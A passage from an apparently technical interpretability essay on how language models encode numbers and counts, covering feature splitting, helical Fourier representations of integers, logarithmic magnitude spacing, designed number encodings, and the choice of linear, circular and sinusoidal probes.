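The weights that read the residual stream can also reveal local units. One can take the dot product of a neuron's input weights with each value mean and check whether it exceeds the neuron's threshold only over a limited range, such as counts of 35 to 55. Attention heads can be similarly selective. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, several heads detect the approaching end of a line, each responding most strongly at a different distance from it.

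The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends testing whether split features have distinct causal roles. It describes a data distribution on which a random dictionary of 1,000 features achieves a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two, so splitting can lower the loss even when the new directions are meaningless. For the character count, one could remove the part of the activation along one feature's direction and record which counts are affected, then repeat this as a control with a direction halfway between two neighbouring features. The two results should differ if the model has local units that match the features. If it uses only the smooth curve, the effects should be the same except for a shift of half a tile.

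### Two descriptions of one object

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same representation. At a given count, two or three features are active, and their relative strengths specify a point between their directions. This is how ten features can closely reconstruct the mean activations for 150 values.

The tuning curves show that the features tile the curve. Each count feature has only one peak, while features aligned with the later principal components would have several, because those components rise and fall several times along the line. The number of features alone would not show this. The count occupies six dimensions, so a dictionary with one feature for each sign of each dimension would have twelve, close to the number observed.

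The two descriptions are also equivalent for what the model does with the count. An attention head that compares the count with the line width can be described as acting on every pair of count and width features, or as rotating one curve relative to the other. If there were ten features for each quantity, the first description would need 100 interaction strengths for a single head, while the second would need one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this added complexity a "complexity tax". The description in terms of features is correct up to the reconstruction error, but it is more complicated than necessary.

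The simpler description takes more work to find because a researcher has to know which quantity to average over. This is feasible for a character count but hard for concepts that no obvious number describes. Newer methods are designed to find multidimensional structure directly. Fel, Kowal and Byun describe Block-Sparse Featurizers, which break activations into subspaces with several dimensions instead of single directions. They report simpler explanations and finer steering in vision models, but those results do not show how well the method works for quantities in language models.

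### Grouping the features of one quantity

To find the features that represent a quantity, one can rank all features by how much their average activity varies with its value, as T-Tech did for the character count. If the features tile a curve, a complete group should have activity peaks across the full range of values.

Features of one quantity also have a characteristic pattern of joint activity. Bhalla and colleagues model it with

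p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if not, and hᵢ accounts for how often it is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features are active together more often than the rest of the model explains, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Both signs matter. If only neighbours among ten features are active together, 9 of the 45 pairs would have positive couplings and 36 negative ones, so a search for features that are all active at once would miss the group.

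In a test on colours, weekdays and temperatures, these couplings clearly separated the three groups. A simpler measure, how often one feature is active when another is, also separated them, but the similarity of the feature directions did not. The test covered only nine features, three per concept. Features that are widely spaced on a curve need not point in similar directions, although neighbouring count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are closely spaced, do.

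T-Tech also checked whether the selected features together preserve the curve, by projecting the value means onto the space those features span. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the projected path nearly matched the original in the first five principal components, but GPT-2 showed larger gaps. This test is lenient because it ignores the features' activities, so any set of directions that spans the right space would pass. Gurnee and colleagues used a stricter test, rebuilding the activations from the features' own activities.

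Automatic labels are a poor guide to these groups. A language model typically writes them after reading passages in which a feature is highly active, and passages that share a character count may have no words or subject in common. T-Tech found that the labels often sounded plausible but missed that the features track position. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the work by Bhalla and colleagues, describes one feature on the temperature curve labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another with a label about extreme heat. Each label fits its end of the curve, but neither shows that the two features belong to one scale.

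Reading the passages oneself may not reveal what each feature does either. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but could tell their roles apart only after measuring them on text wrapped at known widths.

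## Written numbers, which carry both codes

A model has to compute a character count, but it receives a written number such as 37 directly, often as a single token. It represents the number with a magnitude direction and circles that mark remainders, such as the last digit. Researchers have described this code as a straight line, as a logarithmic line and as a set of circles, in models as closely related as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Most of these descriptions are compatible, because each method of measurement picks up a different part of the code.

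### A line and four circles

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) studies how three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers between 0 and 99. Llama-3.1-8B solves 98 per cent of these problems, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent. To find how GPT-J represents numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark took its residual stream after the first layer for each number from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a series into waves of different periods. The strongest high-frequency waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component also increased almost linearly with the number.

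The formula they fitted contains both patterns:

h(a) = C·B(a), with

B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)).

The matrix C has one column for each of the nine functions, and the column for a is a magnitude direction. Each sine-cosine pair places the number on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix, because with a single circle it would be an ordinary corkscrew. (The sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so the shape occupies at most eight dimensions.)

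The table compares 37 with a number ten higher and a number one higher.

| Term | 37 | 47 | 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 37 | 47 | 38 |
| Angle, period 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° |
| Angle, period 5 | 144° | 144° | 216° |
| Angle, period 10 | 252° | 252° | 288° |
| Angle, period 100 | 133.2° | 169.2° | 136.8° |

The numbers 37 and 47 have the same positions on the three fast circles and differ only in the value term and on the slow circle. The numbers 37 and 38 are close in value but are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. If every circle had a radius of 1 and there were no value term, 37 would be 0.62 away from 47 and 2.40 away from 38. In GPT-J, circles with longer periods have larger radii, so the slow terms contribute more to the distance, and numbers generally get further apart as their difference increases. The similarities between numbers still show a clear period of 10.

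The fast circles are place codes for the number's remainders rather than for the number itself, because the similarity recovers completely every ten numbers. The slow circle gives each number from 0 to 99 its own location, but it puts 99 next to 0, and only the value term keeps the two ends apart. The fit cannot cleanly separate the slow circle from the value term, because the sine with period 100 has a correlation of −0.78 with the number over this range.

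### What the model uses for addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching, which means replacing an activation in one run with an activation from another. On a problem such as 12 + 30, they replaced the model's activation at "12" with the fitted helix for 37 and measured how much the score for the answer 67 rose. They averaged this increase over 100 pairs of problems and compared several substitutes for the activation, each at its best layer.

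| Substitute for the activation | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| Actual activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the value term | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

Patching with the helix produced 86 per cent of the full effect. This was more than nine principal components produced, so the helix seems to capture what is used for addition and not just the largest differences between activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still beat the principal components when patching was done with the remaining numbers.

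Dropping the value term lowers performance by only 5 percentage points, but the model may still rely heavily on magnitude, because the slow circle also encodes it. A better test would keep the value term and the three fast circles and drop the slow circle.

The helix is less complete for other tasks. It recovers 7.05 of 7.45 for subtracting 23, but only 5.16 of 7.86 for multiplying by 1.5, where nine principal components recover 6.65. The principal components also do better for whole-number division by 5 and for solving x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as a sign of further structure. The first principal component jumps at 100, so longer numbers probably have a separate representation.

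A model may add circles to a line because the line alone is too imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, and then added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. One would expect the line to do this badly. The numbers 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9, so this R² implies a typical error of 28.9 × √0.003 = 1.6. If the errors are independent, the sum of two numbers has a typical error of 2.2. Rounding gives the right sum only if the combined error is below 0.5, which happens 18 per cent of the time if the errors are normally distributed.

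A fast circle fixes the last digit much more precisely, since neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, but it doesn't encode the tens. The earlier *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, by Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), describes a similar split. The feed-forward layers mainly use slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly use fast waves to work out remainders, such as whether the answer is even. Models trained from scratch on addition used only slow waves and were less accurate. Giving them number embeddings from a pretrained model fixed the problem.

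GPT-J's mistakes fit a code with several scales, which makes gross errors when its fast part is right and its slow part is wrong. Of the model's wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent are 10 too low and 27.9 per cent are 10 too high. The last digits of the two numbers being added sum to more than 10 no more often in these cases than in others, which is evidence against Kantamneni and Tegmark's first suspicion, that the model was failing to carry. The model's final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so answers 10 away from the right one also score highly.

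Circles also make addition simple in principle, because adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 37 + 25 on the circle with period 10, 252° + 180° = 432°, which is the same angle as 72°. That is the angle for 2, the last digit of 62. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activation just before the answer closely fits a helix for the sum, and that the feed-forward parts of GPT-J's layers 14 to 18 build this helix. They could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and the fit was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B.

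The inputs to the GPT-J neurons involved follow waves with the same periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A wave with period 100 has at most one peak between 0 and 99, so a neuron with that input would look like the peaked neurons that Wu and colleagues found for written numbers. Those neurons multiply two readings, whereas GPT-J's take a single linear reading of the normalised residual stream, so the peaks in GPT-J are better evidence for a curve.

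### A periodic peak without a readable remainder

A Fourier spectrum is weaker evidence than patching. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, including word embeddings that predate transformers. The peaks also appear in a count of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in text, so a network that learned only how common each number is could have the same peaks.

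*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number embeddings of eight models from three families all have the same 63 strongest frequencies. This agreement could reflect a shared code or just shared word frequencies. The paper's probes recover numbers in ordinary sentences from most layers, which is better evidence that models maintain a code.

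Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe can fail to read a number's remainder after division by T even when the embeddings have strong power at period T. They group the numbers by remainder and take the mean embedding of each group. The power at period T and its harmonics equals the number of embeddings times the variance of these means. If the power is zero, the means are identical, so the probe can't use them to tell the remainders apart. If the power is large, the means differ, but the embeddings within each group may vary so much more that the probe still fails.

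One of their examples uses a single dimension. Write n as 10m + r, where r is the last digit, and let

e(n) = 5r + 31m = 3.1n + 1.9r.

This puts 37 at 128, 38 at 133 and 47 at 159. The result is a straight line plus a small sawtooth, which produces a peak at period 10. But the numbers from 0 to 999 that end in 7 stretch from 35 to 3,104, nearly the whole length of the line, and a linear classifier with ten outputs can only cut the line into ten intervals. Its accuracy on the last digit therefore stays within about a percentage point of chance. A slightly uneven magnitude direction can thus produce a periodic peak without a circle.

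The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text and tested whether a linear probe could read the last digit from the embeddings of numbers not used to train the probe. They also altered the text or the parts of it available to the model. Scores range from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

| Model and training | Score for the last digit |
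|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | near 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 39 |
| Transformer, at most 8 numbers visible together | 77 |
| Transformer, one number visible at a time | 45 |
| Transformer, context of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped in from other documents | 29 |
| Transformer, each number redrawn at random by frequency | near 0 |

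All the transformers, altered and unaltered, have the peaks, and so does the LSTM, which has more power at period 10 than the transformer. The LSTM's representations of numbers with the same last digit also vary far more in some directions than in others, and the differences between digits lie in the directions where that variation is largest. Residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, reduce this imbalance about eightfold. The results with altered texts suggest that a readable remainder depends on the words around a number, the other numbers nearby and a long enough context. The training algorithm also matters, since changing it lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 72.

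The transformer scored 96 for whether a number is even but only 64 for the remainder after division by 5, although the last digit determines that remainder. The reason may be that 2 and 7, which have the same remainder, lie opposite each other on the circle with period 10, so a linear probe cannot group them without a separate circle with period 5.

The periods depend on how people write numbers and how the tokenizer splits them. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, with numbers of up to nine digits, the scores for reading remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. The tokenizer splits such numbers into groups of three digits, so the model has to calculate each group of the sum as a remainder after division by 1,000. When every sum fitted into one token, the model didn't have to calculate remainders, and the scores stayed near chance. Training on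 numbers in base 15 made the remainders for 3, 5 and 15 readable instead. The fast circles therefore come from the notation, and there is no reason to expect them for a quantity that a model never sees written down, such as a character count.

In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, linear probes for a number's remainder modulo 2, 5 and 10 all scored above 98. For modulo 7, the probes scored near chance in seven of the models but 84 in DeepSeek-V3. A helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 has no term from which a linear probe could recover the remainder modulo 7, so DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, must have further components.

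### Logarithmic distances

The slow part of the code has its own disagreement, over whether models space numbers evenly or logarithmically. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested this in a preregistered study, for which the independent researcher published the hypotheses and criteria before collecting data. The main models were Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, both tuned to follow instructions. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, such as "The number 30 is a quantity", averaged the activations for each number, and measured the distance between every pair. The two main formulas for the distance d were

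d = a + b·|n₁ − n₂| and d = a + b·|log n₁ − log n₂|.

Under the first formula with a = 0, the distance from 500 to 1,000 is 50 times the distance from 10 to 20. Under the second, the two distances are equal.

The logarithmic formula fitted better than the linear one at all 16 layers tested in each model. It also fitted better for durations from a second to a year and distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. For numbers in Llama's best layers, it explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variance in distances, compared with 14 to 32 per cent for the linear formula. Little of this came from the number of digits, which on its own accounted for 8 to 15 per cent of the variance, compared with 55 to 63 per cent for log-magnitude. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better in a later test on Qwen-2.5-7B.

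Cacioli also fitted the power law |n₁^β − n₂^β|, where β = 1 gives a linear scale and β near 0 a logarithmic one, and found a β of about 0.01. In a large sample of web text, the frequency of whole numbers fell as n^(−0.77). Given that frequency, efficient coding with the logarithmic objective used earlier would place n at a position proportional to n^0.23. The measured compression is therefore stronger than this version of the theory predicts.

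The choice of test numbers limits what this result can show about circles. Sixteen of the 26 numbers are multiples of 10, which all fall at the same point on each of the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The pairs among them, 120 of the 325, therefore can't reveal those circles. Cacioli planned to search for periodic structure only if the other formulas fitted badly. They didn't, so the search never took place.

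The fitted distances do not show that the numbers lie on one line either. The constant a allows for a minimum distance between any two different numbers, which a straight line would not require. Cacioli accepts that many representations would produce similar distances and claims only that the distances are compressed, not that the model stores a logarithm.

### Good spacing and poor judgement

Cacioli also asked the models to compare quantities in forms that discourage reading off digits, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Under Weber's law, which describes much of human perception, accuracy depends on the ratio between two quantities, not their difference. Llama behaved roughly this way. It was right 75.2 per cent of the time when the quantities differed by 5 per cent and 89.2 per cent of the time when one was three times the other. Its Weber fraction, the relative difference it needed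 to tell two quantities apart reliably, was 0.20. This is within the human range, but the confidence interval was wide (0.04 to 0.36). Mistral was almost as accurate overall (74.8 per cent, compared with Llama's 78.5 per cent), but its accuracy followed the absolute difference more closely than the ratio.

For durations and lengths, both models scored between 47 and 50 per cent, no better than guessing, although the spacing was just as logarithmic. Part of this poor performance may come from the units. The models place "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" far apart, so comparing 200 days with a year requires a conversion. The preregistered plan called for a single-unit version in this case, but Cacioli did not run it.

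Mistral also scored 50 per cent when it had to pick the larger of two numbers in digits, because it kept choosing the same answer position. Cacioli attributes this to a broken link between the representation and the answer. However, both models scored above 97 per cent on the digit comparisons in a separate patching experiment, so the failure probably depends on the prompt. The version of Llama without instruction tuning had equally good spacing and also scored 50 per cent, but it could not follow the instruction. Logarithmic spacing alone therefore does not produce correct comparisons, but it is unclear how much of the failure concerns magnitude. In the patching experiment, changing the magnitude direction had little effect in the layers with the clearest spacing.

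### Why one study finds a logarithm and another a line

Cacioli uses the logarithmic distances to reconcile two earlier results from 2025. AlQuabeh and colleagues examined the overall arrangement of number representations with principal components and partial least squares, and found logarithmic spacing. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes and found that they predicted the number itself better than its logarithm. Cacioli argues that both are right, because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, which is enough for a linear probe to work.

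This explanation is incomplete. If the numbers lay on a single line with logarithmic spacing, a linear probe would predict log n perfectly but n itself with an R² of only 0.76, assuming all numbers from 1 to 1,000 are equally common. Zhu and colleagues found no such advantage for the logarithm.

A representation with several dimensions can have both logarithmic distances and an accurate linear readout. Distance combines the differences in every direction, so the directions with the most variance contribute the most to it. A probe can instead use a direction with little variance in which the numbers happen to be evenly spaced, just as a probe on a corkscrew can read the height regardless of the position around the circle.

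GPT-J shows a mild version of this. The first principal component of its number representations increases almost linearly from 0 to 99, but the distance between two full representations grows more slowly than the difference between the numbers. Circles would have this effect, because two points on a circle can't be further apart than its diameter. The range of numbers also matters, because the jump that Kantamneni and Tegmark found at 100 is outside the range of their two-digit problems but in the middle of Cacioli's logarithmic scale.

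### Encodings built by design

Some researchers choose the code themselves and train a model to use it. One of the simplest such codes is xVal, which Golkar and colleagues proposed in 2023. It uses one learned vector for all numbers and multiplies it by the value, which makes it a pure magnitude direction. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that the values have to fit between −5 and 5, because normalisation would otherwise remove the information in the vector's length.

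Kreitner and colleagues tested numbers from about 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, so they rescaled xVal's inputs logarithmically. If positive and negative numbers each get half of the range, 29 powers of ten must fit into a length of 5. A 1 per cent change in the number is 0.0043 of a power of ten, so it moves the vector by only 0.0043 × 5/29 = 0.00075 of its unit length, but the test numbers have up to 15 significant digits.

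The Fourier number embedding, or FoNE (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025), uses circles instead, an idea taken from the waves that pretrained models learn. It gives each number one sine-cosine pair for every power of ten. For 18, the pair with period 10 has an angle of 288° and the pair with period 100 an angle of 64.8°. To produce a number, the model outputs one pair for each digit, and the decoder picks the closest of the ten possible digits. Consecutive whole numbers are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, however large they are. Normalisation leaves the circles intact. FoNE has no value term, but the circles with the longest periods indicate the number's rough size.

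FoNE also uses fewer tokens. Zhou and colleagues report that the number 12345.6789 takes one token in FoNE, five in Llama 3.2, and ten with one token per digit. In the version published in 2026, they report that FoNE was the only method to reach 100 per cent accuracy on more than 100,000 arithmetic test problems. To reach 99 per cent accuracy when adding six-digit decimals, it needed 64 times less training data than ordinary number tokens.

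Kreitner and colleagues compared the encodings on a much wider range of numbers. They trained small GPT-2-style models on ordinary text and on comparisons, sorting and basic arithmetic. They included their own encoding, BitTokens, which uses one dimension for each bit of a number as a computer stores it, and does the same for the number's reciprocal.

| Encoding | Code | Range and precision | Result |
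|---|---|---|---|
| xVal | One scaled vector | Inputs between −5 and 5 | Poor on all tasks |
| FoNE | One circle per power of ten | 17 periods for whole digits, 32 for fractions | Learns addition, struggles with multiplication and division |
| BitTokens | One dimension per binary digit | Up to about 10³⁰⁸, 15 to 17 significant digits | Nearly perfect on comparisons and basic arithmetic |

FoNE's weakness with multiplication follows from its geometry. To add two numbers, a network can add the two angles on each circle separately. In multiplication, a digit of the product can depend on digits in other places. For example, 0.5 × 14 is 7 but 0.5 × 24 is 12, so the units digit of the product depends on the tens digit of one factor. Kreitner and colleagues prove that a network has to combine several circles from each number to get even one circle of the product, and in effect has to decode both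 numbers, multiply them and encode the result. FoNE's perfect scores do not contradict this, because the proof concerns how hard multiplication is to learn across a wide range and does not rule out learning it on a narrower one.

Putting log x on the circles instead of x reverses the problem. Multiplication then becomes an addition of angles, but addition no longer has a simple rule. Kreitner and colleagues tried to give a model both versions and let it choose between them, without success. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a different combination,

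num(x) = W·φ(x) + MLP(log₁₀(|x| + 1)) + e_sign(x),

where φ(x) contains sine-cosine pairs with periods from 0.001 to 10¹², MLP is a small network that receives the logarithm, and the last term marks the sign. This comes close to building in what pretrained models seem to learn, with circles for the exact digits and a separate signal for the rough size.

Kreitner and colleagues' comparison supports the earlier arithmetic on precision, but it is weak evidence about which code is better for storing a quantity. The most successful encoding uses binary digits, which are neither a magnitude direction nor a place code, since the neighbours 7 and 8 differ in all four digits (0111 and 1000). The encodings also differ in how the model outputs a number and in what training penalises, and nearly all the arithmetic tasks reward exact digits. A fairer test would use the same output method for both codes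 and include tasks that need only a rough size, where a magnitude direction might do just as well.

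## Reading the value with a probe

Once we know whether a model represents a quantity as a line or a curve, we can choose a probe that suits that shape. A probe that assumes the wrong shape can miss a value that the model stores precisely. In the table, h is the activation vector and x̂ is the estimate. The first two methods suit a magnitude direction and the other three suit a place code.

| Method | Formula | Data needed | Error to report |
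|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the value | x̂ = w·h + b | Tokens across the whole range | Typical error in units of x |
| Regression on the logarithm | log₂ x̂ = w·h + b | Positive values, spread over all sizes | Median relative error |
| Classifier | The x with the largest wₓ·h + bₓ | Many tokens for every value | Share exactly right and typical error |
| Sine and cosine | x̂ = (T/2π) × the angle of the point (w₁·h + b₁, w₂·h + b₂) | Tokens all round the circle and a known period T | Typical error, measured the short way round |
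| Nearest point on the curve | The x that minimises ‖P(h − h₀) − g(x)‖ | Value means at enough points to fit g | Typical error and share of gross errors |

For a magnitude direction h₀ + f(x)·v, a weighted sum of the activation's entries can recover f(x), so f(x) is the right target for the regression. If the model spaces values logarithmically, the target is log x. Activation vectors have thousands of entries, so the regression also needs a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression chooses the w and b that minimise

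Σ(f(x) − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the training tokens and λ sets the penalty.

A classifier has a separate weight vector for each value and treats the values as unordered, so it cannot predict a value that is missing from its training data. Its probabilities can show uncertainty, such as an even split between 2 and 4, that a single estimate of 3 would not.

The sine and cosine method fits one regression to cos(2πx/T) and another to sin(2πx/T), so it can read values that were not in its training data. For an open range such as a character count, T should be longer than the range so that the two ends don't map to nearby points. The nearest-point method first uses P to project the activation onto the dimensions that the curve occupies. If the signal's strength varies, comparing directions is better than comparing distances.

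### Ten digits on a circle

A small example shows how far two methods can disagree. Place the digits 0 to 9 on a circle at 36-degree intervals, so that digit d is at (cos 36°d, sin 36°d). The best linear regression on these ten points is

d̂ = 4.5 − 1.00·cos(36°d) − 3.08·sin(36°d).

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
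| Angle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The regression has an R² of 0.63, but rounding its output gives the wrong value for eight digits, and its outputs for 4 and 5 fall exactly halfway between two integers. The angle computed from the same two coordinates gives every digit correctly.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan found this contrast in a real model in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025). They gave Gemma 2 2B 800 additions of three-digit numbers and tried to read the first digit of the model's answer from the residual stream at the equals sign. Linear regression did badly at every layer. A circular probe, which reads the angle, reached about 92 per cent accuracy in the last four or five layers, as did a ten-way classifier and a small neural network.

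When two three-digit numbers add up to less than 1,000, their sum begins with a digit from 2 to 9. On the circle above, the best linear regression for these eight digits gets four of them wrong even without noise, so a circular code could explain much of the failure.

The circular probe needs only two weight vectors, compared with ten for the classifier, but it depends more on the exact shape. When the additions were steps in longer word problems, its accuracy levelled off at around 85 per cent, while the classifier and the neural network reached about 92. The classifier is therefore the safer choice when there is enough data for every value.

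A circular probe can also fail because the model does not arrange the values in a circle. In Fu and colleagues' addition-only models, a circular probe read the last digit with 84 per cent accuracy when the model was trained on nine-digit numbers, but with only 11 per cent, about chance, when it was trained on three-digit numbers. Their ordinary classifier for the remainder after division by T can use T − 1 dimensions, so it could succeed even when the values do not lie on a flat circle.

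Reading a whole number this way requires a circular probe for each digit. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, read every validation number correctly from the best layer of Mistral 7B. Accuracy was especially low in the first three layers. In Llama 3 8B, probes trained on digits read number words from "zero" to "fifty" with a peak accuracy of 68.6 per cent at layer 14.

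### Log-magnitude in constructed text and in papers

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, used ridge regression to predict log₂ x at the last token of a number. Their constructed text contained pairs of numbers with two to nine digits, one in ordinary notation and one in scientific notation. In Mistral-7B, a single probe for both notations had an R² above 0.998 at its best layer and a median relative error of about 2.3 per cent. They calculated this error as 2^m − 1, where m is the median absolute error in log₂ x.

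The median relative error is more informative than R² here because the numbers cover a wide range. Between 10 and a billion, log₂ x runs from 3.3 to 29.9. If log₂ x is spread evenly over that range, its standard deviation is 26.6/√12 = 7.7. An R² of 0.998 would then mean a typical error of 7.7 × √0.002 = 0.34 in log₂ x, which is a factor of 1.27 in x.

The probe did much worse on numbers from scientific papers on arXiv, a preprint server. Its R² was 0.51 and its median relative error was 19 per cent. Together, these figures suggest that it read many numbers fairly well and a minority very badly. A relative error of 19 per cent is an error of 0.25 in log₂ x. If the errors were normally distributed, a median of 0.25 would mean a root-mean-square error of 0.37. An R² of 0.51 would then require log₂ x to have a standard deviation of only 0.53. Most of the numbers would have to lie within a factor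 of about 1.4 of their geometric mean, and numbers in papers surely vary more than that.

Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers have many semantic roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces. This could explain the uneven errors, since one linear probe might work for the common roles and fail for the rest. They also found that a probe trained on decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. They say the probes for constructed text overfit to very specific prompts.

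One probe may still be able to read two kinds of number, however, even if a probe trained on one kind transfers poorly to the other. The probe trained on both notations read them almost perfectly. The low score on papers may therefore come partly from too little training data. Yuchi and colleagues trained on 4,000 numbers from papers, while the activation vectors of Mistral-7B have 4,096 entries, and regression is especially prone to fitting noise when there are about as many examples as entries. One could train on ten times as many numbers, and also fit a separate probe for each role. If the difference in roles explains the low score, the separate probes should still do clearly better than a single probe on the larger dataset.

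### Sinusoidal probes

Linear probes are usually too imprecise to read exact numbers, just as the line fitted to GPT-J was too imprecise to add them. Over the whole numbers from 0 to 999, even an R² of 0.999 leaves a typical error of 9.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, compared four probes on number embeddings, the vectors that number tokens have before the first layer. Each number has only one such vector, so an ordinary classifier cannot be tested on unseen numbers. Their sinusoidal probe can be, because it uses the same learned weights to score every number. It scores each candidate n by comparing a linear projection of the embedding with learned mixtures of fixed sines and cosines of n. The probe chose among only the training numbers during training, and among all 1,000 numbers in the test.

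The sinusoidal probe read unseen numbers almost perfectly in most of the models and consistently beat probes based on the value, its logarithm or its binary digits. All four probes scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers. Among the models, the sinusoidal probe did poorly only on OLMo 2 32B, although that model made errors in just 0.05 per cent of additions and 0.37 per cent of subtractions. A low score can therefore mean that the probe assumes the wrong shape.

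Štefánik and colleagues let the probe learn its own waves. In their version, the score for n is

Σⱼ aⱼ·sin(fⱼn + φⱼ)·(uⱼ·h),

where each vector uⱼ reads one number from the activation, and aⱼ, fⱼ and φⱼ are the amplitude, frequency and phase of the matching wave. The probe picks the n with the largest score. If the vectors of waves all have the same length, this amounts to finding the nearest point on a learned curve.

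The probes were tested on numbers in recipes, medical codes, legal dates and mathematical problems, again using numbers not in the training data. Accuracy depended mainly on whether the probed layer was in the middle of the model or at the end.

| Layers | Probe trained on the same layer | Probe trained on the other layers |
|---|---|---|
| First and last | Most of the scores below 80% | Much lower than in the middle |
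| Middle | Nearly always above 80%, mostly above 90% | Close to 100% |

The middle layers concentrate the number in a few waves, while the first and last layers spread it over many. Štefánik and colleagues think the number is harder to separate from other information about the text when it is spread out.

The training text also mattered. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did not work well on ordinary sentences. Training a probe on constructed prompts can therefore produce one that fails on ordinary text.

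Long numbers span several tokens, and the last token also carries information about the earlier ones. From the last token, the sinusoidal probe recovered the one just before it with 99 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to almost zero for the fifth token back. TunedLens, a general method that translates activations into predicted tokens, recovered earlier tokens at most half of the time and only up to two tokens back. TunedLens alone therefore greatly understates how much of the number the last token holds.

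The probe with learned waves also works on very short lists. When Štefánik and colleagues left out one weekday or month at a time, it identified 6 of 7 weekdays and 11 of 12 months in every model. It always missed the first item, even when they reversed the list. They suspect that the probe has a blind spot at zero.

### Probes that work on one stretch of the curve

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. The text never states the distribution's mean, so the model has to infer it to predict the next number well. The model's activations for means from 300 to 700 form a curve.

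A classifier for nine means, spaced 50 apart, was right 87 per cent of the time at layer 0 and 99 per cent at layer 15. This does not demonstrate fine precision, because the average of 100 sampled numbers has a standard error of only 10, a fifth of the spacing. The classifier's weight vectors change smoothly with the mean, and Sarfati and colleagues approximated the vector for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. A researcher can therefore extend a classifier to values missing from its training data if the representations of those values lie on a smooth curve.

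A single direction did not work along the whole curve. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe at layer 0 to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350, then applied it to pairs of means further along. Its accuracy fell with distance at about the same rate as the similarity between the weight vectors did.

The half circle with five values shows why this happens. The direction that best separates 1 from 2 is the step between their vectors. The step from 2 to 3 is turned 45 degrees from that direction, so only 0.71 of its length lies along it. The step from 3 to 4 is at right angles to it, so the probe gives 3 and 4 the same reading. The step from 4 to 5 changes the reading by −0.71 of its length, so the probe puts 4 and 5 in the wrong order.

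A probe's failure to transfer to a new pair of values is weak evidence of a curve, though, unless one also adjusts its threshold for that pair. On a magnitude direction, a threshold between 300 and 350 puts 400 and 450 on the same side, so the probe's accuracy on that pair would be one half. With a new threshold for each pair, the same direction would still separate the values if they lay on a line, but would fail if they lay on a curve. Here, the bend in the activations is better evidence of a curve.

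### Why reading and writing directions differ

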